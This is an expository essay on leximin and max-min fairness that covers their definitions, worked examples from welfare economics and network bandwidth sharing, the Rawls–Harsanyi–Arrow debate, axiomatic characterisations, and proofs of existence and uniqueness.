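# Leximin and max-min fairness: what they guarantee, how to compute them, and what they cost

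## What max-min fairness and leximin ask for

Max-min fairness selects the division of resources in which the worst-off person is as well off as possible. Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", also breaks ties. If the worst-off people in two divisions are equally well off, leximin compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on, as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter in which they differ. Economists and philosophers use these rules to rank social arrangements, and engineers use them to share network capacity among users. The usual alternative is the utilitarian rule, which selects the division with the largest total welfare, regardless of who receives it.

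### Options as lists of numbers

The utility $u_i$ of person $i$ is a number measuring how well they do under a given option. The option's utility vector $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ lists the utilities of all $n$ people. Resources and physical limits determine which utility vectors are achievable. The set $U$ of all achievable vectors is the feasible set, and an allocation rule is a way of picking a member of $U$.

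The rule does not depend on where the vectors came from. This simplifies the study of communication networks, where engineers had been proving the same results separately for each kind of network. *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (Radunović and Le Boudec, 2006) showed that whether a max-min fair allocation exists depends only on the shape of the feasible set.

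Suppose, then, that three people can reach exactly three options:

$$A = (4,4,4) \qquad B = (4,6,9) \qquad C = (3,60,60)$$

The first test, before any question of fairness, is Pareto efficiency. A vector $u$ is Pareto efficient if no other $v$ in $U$ has $v_i \ge u_i$ for every person and $v_i > u_i$ for at least one. Option A fails because B leaves the first person at 4 and gives the other two more. B and C both pass because moving from either one to the other makes someone worse off.

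The maximin rule makes the smallest entry as large as possible:

$$\max_{u \in U} \; \min_i \, u_i$$

The max-min value, which is the highest smallest entry available, is 4. A and B both reach it, so the rule accepts either, even though B would give out an extra 2 and 5 units without reducing anyone's share. Radunović and Le Boudec call this waste the main problem with the rule.

Leximin sorts the entries of each vector in rising order, $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$, and ranks $u$ above $v$ if $u_{(k)} > v_{(k)}$ at the first position $k$ where the sorted vectors differ. B ranks above A because its second-lowest entry is 6 and A's is 4. C ranks below both because its lowest entry is 3 and theirs is 4, so its two 60s don't affect the result. Sorting also removes the information about who gets which amount, so $(1,2,3)$ and $(3,1,2)$ rank equally. The economist Amartya Sen (1979),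 in *Equality of What?*, accordingly counts two distributions that match at every rank as equally good.

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum $\sum_i u_i$. Nash welfare, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product $\prod_i u_i$.

| Option | Smallest entry | Second smallest | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 19 | 216 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 123 | 10,800 |

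The sum and the product are both much higher under C. Leximin selects B, which gives the group 104 fewer units than the 123 it could have had. Economists call this loss, as a share of the possible total, the price of fairness, and here it is about 85%. Compared with C, B gives the first person one more unit, the second 54 fewer and the third 51 fewer.

Network engineers know Nash welfare by another name, proportional fairness, and they define it through percentage changes. *Differentiated End-to-End Internet Services using a Weighted Proportional Fair Sharing TCP*, a paper on a modified version of the internet's main transmission protocol, calls a feasible vector $x$ proportionally fair if every other feasible $y$ satisfies

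$$\sum_s \frac{y_s - x_s}{x_s} \le 0.$$

Option C passes. Moving from C to B gives the first person 33% more and the other two 90% and 85% less, so the percentage changes sum to about −142%. Under leximin, however, the first person's gain outweighs the other two's losses.

A/B/C is an extreme case, and the rules often give much closer results. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Nisarg Shah include a milder example. Two people share a cake, the interval from 0 to 1. One cares only about the left two-thirds, the other likes every part equally, and each values the whole cake at 1. If the first person gets a fraction $x$ of the left two-thirds and the second gets everything else, their utilities are $x$ and $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}x$. Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, is largest at $x = \tfrac34$, which gives $(\tfrac34, \tfrac12)$. Leximin equalizes the utilities at $(\tfrac35, \tfrac35)$.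 The sum is largest at $x = 1$, which gives $(1, \tfrac13)$. Here the Nash welfare solution lies between the other two, and leximin's sum is only a tenth below the largest possible.

Leximin isn't quite a rule for equality, even though it gives a level outcome in the cake example. Option A is perfectly equal, and leximin ranks it below B. Sen treats equality of utilities as an incomplete idea because it singles out the case where everyone has the same but doesn't rank the unequal cases; leximin is one way to rank them. Leximin also doesn't always choose the most equal of the efficient options. If $(3,10,11)$ and $(4,5,20)$ are both efficient, the first has the smaller gap between top and bottom, but leximin picks the second. In *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, Shenoy and Martin (1983) proved that leximin is equivalent to choosing the most equal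 efficient option in a society of two classes, if "most equal" means the smallest gap between top and bottom. With more classes, they needed an extra condition on how the classes' fortunes move together.

### Two things called max-min fairness

In economics the phrase "max-min fairness" usually means the maximin rule. In networking it means a property of a single vector, and the property is more demanding. A vector $x$ in $U$ is max-min fair if, for every $y$ in $U$ and every person $s$ with $y_s > x_s$, there is some person $t$ with

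$$y_t < x_t \le x_s.$$

An allocation is max-min fair if raising anyone's share requires lowering the share of someone who has no more than they do. Informal definitions often refer to an "already smaller" share instead, but that wording would rule out an even split of a link between two users, because each could gain only by taking from someone with an equal share.

An example from Radunović and Le Boudec shows the difference between the two meanings. Two senders transmit to one receiver. The first sender's own line carries at most 7 units, the second's at most 3, and both then use a common line that carries 8. The second sender can never get more than 3, so the max-min value is 3, and the maximin rule accepts every allocation from $(3,3)$ to $(5,3)$. Only $(5,3)$ is max-min fair. At $(3,3)$ the first sender could have two more units without taking any from the second. At $(5,3)$ the first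 sender could gain only by taking from the second, who has less, and the second cannot gain because its own line is full. This allocation also achieves the highest possible total, since the common line can carry only 8 units.

So an engineer who reports a max-min fair allocation is promising more than an economist who reports a maximin one, because the engineer means leximin. *On Determining the Fair Bandwidth Share for ABR Connections in ATM Networks (2016)*, which deals with an older telecommunications standard, describes the calculation in terms of the "unhappiest source": maximise the smallest allocation, set that user aside, and repeat with the remaining users and capacity.

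Whenever a max-min fair vector exists, it is the only leximin optimum. Radunović and Le Boudec proved that one exists if the feasible set is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (containing every weighted average of any two of its members). Divisible goods such as bandwidth, money or time usually produce sets of this kind. Convexity isn't necessary, though. The feasible set in the three-option example isn't convex, but option B is still max-min fair, because moving to C raises two people at the expense of someone who has less than either.

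Without convexity, a leximin optimum may not be max-min fair. If the only options are $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$, leximin ranks them equally, but neither is max-min fair, since in each the person with 1 could gain at the expense of the person with 3. If the options are $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$, leximin picks $(3,1)$, but again neither is max-min fair. Radunović and Le Boudec constructed their counterexamples by hand and knew of no real network that behaves this way. Indivisible goods easily produce the same problem. If two people want one house equally, the options are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and neither is max-min fair.

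Ye Xia, in *Some Results on Max-min Fairness for Resource Sharing*, concludes that networking could manage with leximin alone, and that the extra condition in the max-min fair definition "adds little but is only constraining". That seems right, because although the person with 1 in $(3,1)$ can complain that they could have more if someone richer had less, the swap to $(1,2)$ would leave that richer person with 1 instead.

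### Where the rules came from

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier were the first to propose leximin, in their 1961 paper *How to Cut a Cake Fairly*. They wanted to divide a cake among people who may value its parts differently, making the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Their key result, which Shah's slides still rely on, is that the feasible utility vectors of a cake form a compact and convex set.

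The idea became famous through political philosophy. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition) defends a "difference principle", which holds that once everyone has equal basic liberties and a fair chance at every position, inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The principle is meant for judging a society's main institutions by the prospects of a representative member of each class, not for dividing a particular stock of goods among particular people.

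Rawls also states the tie-breaking form, which he calls the lexical difference principle, but sets it aside. It would matter only when the better-off could gain without affecting the worst-off, as in the step from A to B. He thought such cases unlikely in practice because, where the possible gains at the top are significant, "there will surely be some way" to pass part of them down. That is a guess about whole economies, where taxes and wages can transfer gains from one class to another, and it doesn't apply to a choice among a few fixed options.

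Economists kept the tie-breaking version of maximin. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, traces the exchange between Sen and Rawls to 1968, when they taught a joint course on social justice at Harvard with the economist Kenneth Arrow, and each had a book in manuscript. Sen's book, *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, appeared in 1970 and applied the maximin rule repeatedly, from the worst-off upward. Rawls cites it for the lexical principle. Mongin and Pivato, in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, give Sen's reason: the repeated version breaks maximin's ties in favour of options that help someone and hurt nobody. Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, then stated the utilitarian, maximin and lexicographic rules together in symbols for the problem of dividing a fixed income. According to Gilardone, the name "leximin" dates from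 a 1976 paper of his. *Who are the least advantaged?*, a later paper on the difference principle, opens by remarking that most writers have settled for the leximin version.

"Maximin" is also the name of a decision theory rule under which a single person facing great uncertainty picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Rawls avoided the word in his book for this reason, but three years after the first edition he used it in the title of *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*. There, Rawls (1974) stressed that the rule for fair shares and the rule for risky choices are "two very different things".

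Engineers took up the idea in the 1980s to deal with congestion. When users send a network more traffic than it can carry, queues grow and packets are lost, so somebody must decide whose traffic to hold back. The standard source is the textbook *Data Networks* (Bertsekas and Gallager, 1992; first edition 1987). Radunović and Le Boudec credit it with the definition of the max-min fair vector, the proof that a feasible set can have at most one, and the classic example of flows that each follow a single path.

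All these fields compare vectors in the same way, but the entries measure different things. In a network they are data rates, in a cake problem they are each person's own valuation of their slice, and in Sen's leximin they are levels of welfare. Sen noted in 1979 that the criterion of maximising the worst-off person's utility is often attributed to Rawls, though not by Rawls himself. Rawls compares people by an index of primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, rather than by utility.

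## Choosing the utilities to compare and accepting absolute priority

To apply leximin, you need to judge which of two people is worse off, but not by how much, or whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. The utilitarian rule adds up gains and losses across people, so it needs a common unit, but who started out lower makes no difference.

Leximin ranks $(2,3)$ above $(1,100)$, while the utilitarian rule, which compares sums, ranks them the other way round. Replacing every utility $u$ by $-1/u$ keeps all the numbers in the same order and gives $(-0.5,-0.33)$ and $(-1,-0.01)$. Leximin still favours the first option, but the utilitarian rule now favours it too, by −0.83 to −1.01. If we instead add 50 to the first person's original utility under both options, we get $(52,3)$ and $(51,100)$. The sums still differ by 96, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same, but leximin switches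 to $(51,100)$ because the second person's 3 is now the lowest number in either vector.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, stated both tests as axioms. If only levels are comparable, the ranking must not change when the same increasing function is applied to everyone's utility. If only gains are comparable, it must not change when a separate constant is added to each person's utility. Leximin satisfies only the first axiom, and the utilitarian rule satisfies only the second.

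Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, counted it in maximin's favour that Rawls's system is "epistemologically less demanding" than the sum of utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought this advantage illusory once anyone compares people at all. Both have a point. A nurse can often tell which of two patients is worse off without being able to put a number on the gap, and can then use leximin but not the sum. But someone who already has a table of utilities has assumed far more than a ranking, so leximin's weaker information requirement gives them no reason to prefer it.

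### Raw utilities, scaled utilities or goods

Suppose two people divide one unit of something. Person 1 gets utility $x$ from a share $x$. Person 2 gets ten times their share, so $10(1-x)$ from what is left. Leximin raises the smaller utility until the two are equal:

$$x = 10(1-x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \tfrac{10}{11}.$$

Person 1 receives 91% of the unit because they benefit so little from it. If we instead divide each person's utility by the most that person could get, which is 1 for person 1 and 10 for person 2, the equation becomes $x = 1-x$ and each person gets half.

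| Rule | Person 1's share | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin on raw utilities | 10/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| Leximin on scaled utilities | 1/2 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Which row is right depends on why the utilities differ by a factor of ten. If the unit is food and person 1 has an illness that makes them absorb only a tenth of what they eat, giving them 10/11 feeds both people equally well, and anyone who cares about hunger should take that division seriously. If person 1 filled in a questionnaire that ran from 0 to 1 and person 2 filled in one that ran from 0 to 10, the 10/11 results only from the different ranges. Scaling gives person 1 half whatever the multiplier, so it corrects for the questionnaires but would also ignore the illness.

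In bargaining theory, the scaled version is called the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed it in 1975. It gives everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had, with gains measured from what they would have without an agreement. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, cite the 1975 paper as the axiomatic basis of max-min fairness, so it is worth checking whether an author has scaled the utilities before applying the rule. With three or more people, equal fractions can be wasteful. If two people split one unit and a third has a unit that nobody else can use, equal fractions leave all three at one half. Leximin on the scaled utilities gives the third person the whole unit.

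A drawback of scaling is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. For example, two divisions that give person 1 shares of 0.6 and 0.45 have scaled utilities $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.45, 0.55)$, so leximin picks the second. If we add an option worth 2 to person 1 and nothing to person 2, person 1's maximum becomes 2 and the scaled utilities become $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $(0.225, 0.55)$. Leximin now picks the first division and ranks the new option last. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which d'Aspremont and Gevers assume in all their theorems about rules. They also showed that if each person's utility has its own arbitrary unit, the ranking cannot use any comparisons between people, and Arrow's impossibility theorem then leaves only dictatorship. Scaled leximin avoids this result only because its ranking of two options depends on the other available options.

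Rawls avoids the problem of welfare scales by comparing people's holdings of primary goods. In the two-person example, this gives each person half, which coincidentally matches scaled leximin. If person 2's utility were ten times the square root of their share, scaled leximin would give person 1 about 62% of the unit, while comparing goods would still give each person half. In Arrow's example, one person is content with water and soy flour and another is desperate without vintage claret and plovers' eggs, but Rawls's measure counts them as equally well off if they have the same income.

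That is easy to accept for claret. Arrow's harder case was a haemophiliac who, at 1973 prices, needed about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. An index of income ranks this person equal to a healthy person with the same income. Adding health to the index fixes this, but then somebody must decide how much income makes up for how much health, which Arrow thought was in principle as hard as comparing utilities. He was right that the difficulty remains, but it becomes a public decision about a short list of goods, which is easier to debate than how two people's mental states compare.

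### Whose utility, and at what moment

The entries of the vector can also stand for groups, as in Rawls's comparison of economic classes, but a group's average can hide the people whom the rule is supposed to protect. Suppose one group of ten has one member at 1 and nine at 11, and a second group has all ten members at 8. The averages are 10 and 8, so leximin over groups gives priority to the second group, while leximin over individuals gives priority to the person at 1. Comparing groups this way also ignores their size. Bertsimas and colleagues use the example of scheduling flights in American airspace, with airlines as the parties. If the vector has one entry per airline, a carrier with five flights counts as much as one with five hundred.

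When outcomes depend on chance, we also have to choose between comparing expected utilities and comparing final ones. Suppose that two people can either toss a coin for a prize worth 1 to whoever wins it or take a safe arrangement worth 0.4 to each. The coin toss gives expected utilities of $(0.5, 0.5)$, so leximin prefers it to $(0.4, 0.4)$. But the toss always ends at $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, so if we compare final utilities, leximin prefers the safe arrangement. Comparing expected utilities counts a fair chance as a benefit even to the person who ends up with nothing.

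Leximin needs only comparisons of utility levels to rank final outcomes, but applying it to expected utilities also requires the sizes of the differences between them. For example, taking the square root of every utility leaves the prize worth 1 and losing worth 0, but raises the safe arrangement from 0.4 to 0.63. The coin toss is still worth 0.5 to each person, so the safe arrangement now wins on expected utility too, even though the order of the outcomes hasn't changed.

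### From two people to everyone

After choosing the utilities, we still have to decide whether to accept leximin's ranking. Leximin follows from three principles, provided the ranking depends only on utility vectors and is transitive (if $u$ is at least as good as $v$, and $v$ as $w$, then $u$ is at least as good as $w$).

- Strong Pareto: an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better.
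- Anonymity: exchanging utilities between people, with the list of numbers unchanged, makes an option neither better nor worse.
- Hammond equity, after the economist Peter Hammond: suppose two options differ only for two people, and one of them is worse off than the other under both options. Then the option that is better for the worse-off one is at least as good. In symbols, if $v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j$ and everybody else has the same under both, $u$ is at least as good as $v$.

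Hammond equity and Pareto together rank $(2,3)$ above $(1,100)$. Hammond equity ranks $(1.5,3)$ at least as high as $(1,100)$, since $1 < 1.5 < 3 < 100$, and Pareto ranks $(2,3)$ above $(1.5,3)$.

Now give the rich person some company, and compare $(1,100,100,100)$ with $(2,3,3,3)$. Each step below involves only two people:

$$(1,100,100,100) \to (1.25,3,100,100) \to (1.5,3,3,100) \to (1.75,3,3,3) \to (2,3,3,3)$$

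Hammond equity justifies the first three steps and Pareto justifies the last. With a million rich people, the chain has a million steps, each of which raises the poor person by less than a millionth of a unit. The argument holds however many rich people there are, because Hammond equity sets no minimum size for the worse-off person's gain and no maximum for the better-off person's loss.

The general proof follows the same pattern. We sort both vectors, which anonymity allows, and suppose they first differ at position $k$, where $u_k > v_k$. Starting from $v$, we take each person above position $k$ who has more under $v$ than under $u$ and lower them to their level under $u$, each time raising person $k$ slightly but keeping them below $u_k$. Hammond equity makes every new vector at least as good as the last. At the end nobody has more than under $u$, and person $k$ has less, so Pareto ranks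 $u$ above the final vector, and so above $v$. If the sorted vectors are identical, anonymity makes them equally good, so the ranking is leximin.

Hammond published this argument in 1976, and d'Aspremont and Gevers restated it the next year with a stricter version of the equity principle, which they called "extremist". Hammond equity deserves the word too. Even with only two people, it allows a loss of 97 to the better-off person for a gain of 1 to the worse-off person, and it would allow the same loss for a gain of a thousandth. I suspect few people who accept the principle notice this, because in the two-person case it sounds like ordinary concern for the poor.

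D'Aspremont and Gevers also derived leximin from the assumption that utility levels can be compared across people but the sizes of gains and losses cannot. Suppose that in one conflict a poor person would rise from 1 to 2 while a rich person falls from 100 to 3. In another, the poor person would again rise from 1 to 2, but the rich person falls only from 3.01 to 3. An increasing function can leave 1, 2 and 3 unchanged and turn 3.01 into 100, so if only levels are comparable, the ranking must settle both conflicts the same way. If people with nothing at stake also don't influence the result, the only possible rules are leximin, which always favors the worse-off person, and leximax, which always favors the better-off. An equity condition then rules out leximax.

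Blackorby and Bossert argue that richer information about well-being is the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem, and the results can be ordered by how much of that information is available. D'Aspremont and Gevers left open the case where both levels and gains are comparable. According to Sakamoto's *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025), Deschamps and Gevers settled it in 1978.

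| What people can compare | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Neither levels nor gains | Dictatorship by one named person |
| Gains only | The utilitarian rule |
| Levels only | Leximin or leximax |
| Levels and gains | Leximin, or a rule that follows the sum whenever the sums differ |

The third row, which is sometimes used to argue for leximin, supports it only weakly because it derives absolute priority by ignoring the sizes of gains and losses. Anyone who thinks a loss of 97 is larger than a loss of 0.01 has information that the axiom discards.

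### Where the ranking jumps

Leximin ranks $(1.0001, 1.0001)$ above $(1,100)$, even though the first person gains only 0.0001 units and the second loses almost 99. The ranking is the same for any gain above zero, however small. If the first person gains nothing, leximin ranks $(1,100)$ above $(1,1)$, because the lowest entries tie and the second-lowest entries decide.

Mathematicians call such a ranking discontinuous. The maximin rule doesn't have this fault, since it treats $(1,1)$ and $(1,100)$ as equally good. Leximin's tie-breaking causes the discontinuity, and it also means that no formula giving each vector a single score can reproduce leximin when utilities vary continuously. In practice, if nobody can measure utility to four decimal places, an error too small to notice can decide who gets the other 99 units. Rounding inside a computer can do the same.

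### Harsanyi and Arrow against Rawls

Arrow objected that maximin would apparently require a society to adopt medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. He wrote that such procedures can easily exist.

The economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* argues that the principle leads to absurd decisions. In one example, you can have a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which has a small chance of crashing. Under maximin, you should stay in New York. In another example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Giving priority to the worse-off patient means treating the one with cancer.

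Unlike the other example, the Chicago job is a case against maximin as a rule for one person's risky choices, a rule Rawls had seemed to rely on. His principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they will be. As Arrow reconstructed the argument, they would look to the worst outcome because a whole life is at stake and they have no sound probabilities to work with. Harsanyi, and William Vickrey before him, had used much the same set-up to defend the utilitarian rule. If you have an equal chance of being any of $n$ people, your expected utility is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$, so you choose the option with the largest average utility.

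Arrow added that the utilities in this calculation already reflect people's dislike of risk. He also showed that maximin is the extreme case of the same approach. Take the family of rules that maximise

$$W = \Big(\sum_i u_i^{-a}\Big)^{-1/a},$$

where a larger $a$ means greater aversion to risk. As $a$ grows without limit, $W$ approaches the smallest utility. At $a=1$ the formula already ranks $(2,3)$ above $(1,100)$, so that choice needs no exotic attitude. To rank $(1.0001,1.0001)$ above $(1,100)$, $a$ has to exceed about 6,900. Somebody that cautious would take a certain 1.0001 over an even chance of 1 or 100.

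Rawls replied in a 1974 paper by promising reasons for the fairness rule that were "completely independent" of the rule for risky choices. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he conceded that Arrow and Harsanyi had "not unreasonably" read him as relying on a great aversion to uncertainty, which he called "a very weak argument". The proper reasons, he wrote, are ideas such as publicity and reciprocity, meaning roughly that people can defend the principle to one another openly and that those who gain more do so on terms that also benefit those with less. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, similarly reads Harsanyi's equal probabilities as expressing an ideal of impersonality and Rawls's refusal of probabilities as expressing autonomy and reciprocity. On this reading, neither man made a mistake in decision theory.

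This answers the Chicago job example, but it doesn't fully justify Rawls's absolute priority. In the 2001 book he compares the difference principle with a rival that maximises average utility subject to a guaranteed minimum. Reciprocity is a good reason not to enrich the better-off at the expense of the worse-off, but it is much less clear why reciprocity should require the better-off to give up 99 units so that someone else can gain a ten-thousandth of a unit.

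Rawls can reply to the pneumonia example that a doctor with one dose is not choosing a society's institutions. This reply works for Rawls but not for a hospital, charity or network operator that applies leximin directly to its own allocations, which is how most people outside philosophy use the rule.

That reply doesn't answer Arrow's example of expensive treatment, because how to fund medicine is a question about institutions. Restricting the comparison to primary goods does answer it, since a very sick person with an average income then isn't among the least advantaged and has no unlimited claim. But the same restriction leaves out the haemophiliac's special need, and including health in the index brings back at least part of the problem. To recognise the special need without allowing an unlimited claim, Rawls would have to limit the priority of health, which is the kind of trade-off that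 absolute priority rules out.

Rawls's remaining reply was that the awkward cases won't occur, because in a just society the fortunes of the classes are "close-knit" and gains at the top continuously improve the position at the bottom. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. The assumption is also self-defeating, because if everyone's satisfaction does rise together, maximin and the sum of utilities recommend the same policies and the choice between them makes no difference. Arrow did find one case where the claim holds. When taxes on the able are so high that they work much less, a further increase raises less money for the poor, so both groups gain from a cut. That explains why maximin doesn't demand perfectly equal incomes, but it doesn't show that tiny gains at the bottom never require huge losses elsewhere.

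### Many small gains against one large loss

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example that supports leximin's priority for the worst-off. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is receiving painful shocks, and freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many millions are watching. Arrow's example of a treatment that impoverishes everyone counts against giving the worst-off absolute priority. A reasonable person might therefore want to keep only part of leximin, holding that tiny gains to many well-off people never justify a large loss to a badly-off one, but that large gains to nearly everyone can justify a tiny loss to one.

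Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, proved that these two views are very hard to hold together. Their result uses weak Pareto (an option that is better for everyone is better), the Pigou–Dalton principle (moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off person, without changing the total or reversing their positions, never makes things worse), and replication invariance (copying a whole society several times doesn't change which of two options is better).

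A numerical version shows how the conflict arises. Start with a society of ten, one person at 10 and nine at 100.

1. Let the poor person lose 1 so that each of the others gains 20. Someone who accepts large gains for nearly everyone agrees that 9 and 120 are at least as good as 10 and 100.
2. Copy the society 200 times. There are now 200 poor people and 1,800 rich ones, and the judgement stands.
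3. Give one poor person 5 units at a cost of 1 to each rich person. Someone who sides with Jones agrees that this is no worse, however many rich people there are.
4. Spread the 5 units among the 200 poor people, so that each is up by 0.025. Pigou–Dalton approves.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 another twenty times. The poor are now at 9.525 and the rich at 99.

Everyone is worse off than at 10 and 100, yet the chain of judgements implies that this outcome is at least as good. Other numbers would change only how many copies and repetitions the argument needs. Fleurbaey and Tungodden conclude that anyone who accepts replication invariance and refuses to sacrifice the worst-off for tiny gains to many others must give the worst-off full priority, even when a tiny gain to them means large losses for any number of well-off people.

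Sakamoto derives leximin in this way. He assumes that for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some loss small enough that any number of better-off people should bear it, provided they stay better off. Suppose a gain of 1 justifies a loss of 0.01 to everyone richer. Make 9,700 copies of $(1,100)$ and raise the poor people from 1 to 2 one after another. Each rise lowers every rich person by 0.01, so by the end each of them has lost 97 and stands at 3. The copied society is at least as well off at $(2,3)$ as at $(1,100)$, and by replication invariance so is the original. Sakamoto proves that with anonymity and strong Pareto, only leximin satisfies these conditions for populations of a given size, so a premise that sounds far gentler than Hammond equity leads to the same rule.

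The obvious principle to give up is replication invariance, since a large society might reasonably weigh one person against the rest differently from a small one. Fleurbaey and Tungodden found a rule that works without it, at least when the requirement to aggregate applies only to a population of fixed size. It gives the worst-off person the most weight and multiplies the weight by a constant fraction at each step up the ranking. Sakamoto shows that in a large population, rules like this can still let a small loss to one person outweigh a large gain to nearly everyone, which the rule was meant to prevent. With a million people, weights that shrink by about 1% per rank and utilities entered as square roots, it is better for everyone to have 100 than for one person to have 90, 999 to have 100 and the remaining 999,000 to have 300.

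How Sakamoto resolves the conflict depends on the definition of "many". If a fixed number of large gains can justify a small loss, the conflict with protecting the worst-off returns even without replication invariance or Pigou–Dalton. If the gains must go to a fixed proportion of the population, the two principles are compatible. As an example, he gives a rule that combines average utility with the total shortfall of people below a poverty line, using a weight that changes with the size of the population. But with the line at 0 and a weight of 0.2 on the shortfall, the rule counts it as an improvement to push one person from 0 to −100 so that everybody else can go from 100 to 200. Sakamoto notes that capping the value of high utilities would help, but would also make large gains to people above a certain level almost worthless.

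## What leximin guarantees that the maximin rule does not

Leximin and the maximin rule both give the worst-off person absolute priority, but leximin also rules out waste and usually selects a single utility vector where maximin accepts a range. Under some further conditions, leximin also gives people no reason to envy one another or to lie about what they want.

### A maximin option can leave rooms empty

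In 2014 a large California school district asked for help sharing its unused classrooms with charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. State law requires the sharing to be fair but doesn't define fairness. *Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah, 2018) proposes a lottery. Each school needs a certain number of rooms, all in one building, and accepts only some buildings. Its utility is 1 if it gets the rooms it needs in a building it accepts and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility under a lottery is its probability of getting those rooms.

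One of their examples, with names added here, has four schools and two buildings. The buildings are Hill, which has one free room, and Lake, which has two. Ash needs one room and accepts only Hill. Birch needs one room and accepts either building. Cedar needs one room at Lake, and Dale needs both rooms there.

| Lottery | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Dale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone level | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
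| Spare room to Birch | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leximin | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Cedar and Dale can't use Lake at the same time, so the max-min value is 1/2, and the maximin rule accepts all three lotteries. An optimisation program that only maximises the smallest utility may return any of them. Under the level lottery, one of Lake's rooms is empty whenever Cedar is there. Birch can take that room without making any other school worse off, which gives the lottery in the middle row. This lottery is Pareto efficient, but leximin still improves on it. Ash has Hill to itself when Birch is at Lake, and Ash and Birch can take equal turns at Hill the rest of the time, so both reach 3/4.

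A leximin optimum is always Pareto efficient. If $v$ gives everyone at least as much as $u$ and someone more, then each entry of the sorted $v$ is at least as large as the matching entry of the sorted $u$, and at least one is larger. So $v$ is larger at the first entry where the sorted vectors differ, and $u$ is not a leximin optimum.

Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, though. The middle row of the table is Pareto efficient, and so is option C in the opening example, which leximin rejected.

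### When there is an optimum, and when there is only one

Some feasible sets have no leximin optimum. For example, if one person can have any share of a cake short of the whole, every option has a better one. This can't happen when the feasible set is compact. No single score can represent leximin, so we can't find an optimum by maximising one continuous function over the set, but we can maximise one position at a time, as Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) do in *Lexicographic Optimization*. The smallest entry of a vector varies continuously with the vector, so it reaches a maximum on a compact set. We keep only the vectors that reach this maximum. They also form a compact set, so we can maximise the second-smallest entry over them, and so on through all $n$ positions. Any vector that remains is a leximin optimum. Any finite list of options is compact, so a committee choosing among fixed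 plans always has at least one leximin optimum.

If the set is also convex, it has exactly one leximin optimum. For example, a convex set that contains $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$, which tie, must also contain their midpoint $(2,2)$, which beats both. The general proof also uses the midpoint. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are different leximin optima, so their sorted entries agree. Order the people from lowest to highest by what they get in $x$, and among people who tie, put those who get the same amount in $y$ first. Let $k$ be the first person who gets different amounts in $x$ and $y$. Because the sorted entries agree, $y_k > x_k$, and everyone after $k$ gets at least $x_k$ in $y$. The midpoint of $x$ and $y$ leaves everyone before $k$ unchanged and gives everyone else more than $x_k$, so it beats $x$, which contradicts the optimality of $x$.

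Lotteries make the feasible set convex, because a lottery over two lotteries is itself a lottery. Kurokawa and colleagues used this to prove that each school has the same chance of success under every leximin lottery. The lotteries may differ in who goes where, but no school has a reason to care which one the computer finds. The maximin rule does not guarantee this, as Birch's chances in the table show.

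### Max-min fair vectors and small steps

The max-min fair vector of network engineering, if it exists, is unique, and it is then the only leximin optimum.

Both facts follow from comparing a max-min fair vector $x$ with any other feasible vector $y$. If nobody gains in the move from $x$ to $y$, then somebody loses, so $x$ ranks above $y$ under leximin. If somebody gains, then by the definition of max-min fairness, for each gainer there is a loser who had no more than that gainer under $x$. Let $m$ be the lowest level at which any loser ends up. Every loser had more than $m$ under $x$, so every gainer did too. The people who had $m$ or less therefore keep exactly what they had, and $y$ has the same entries at or below $m$ as $x$, plus at least one more equal to $m$. So $x$ ranks above $y$ in this case too. Two different max-min fair vectors would each have to rank above the other, which is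 impossible, so there is at most one.

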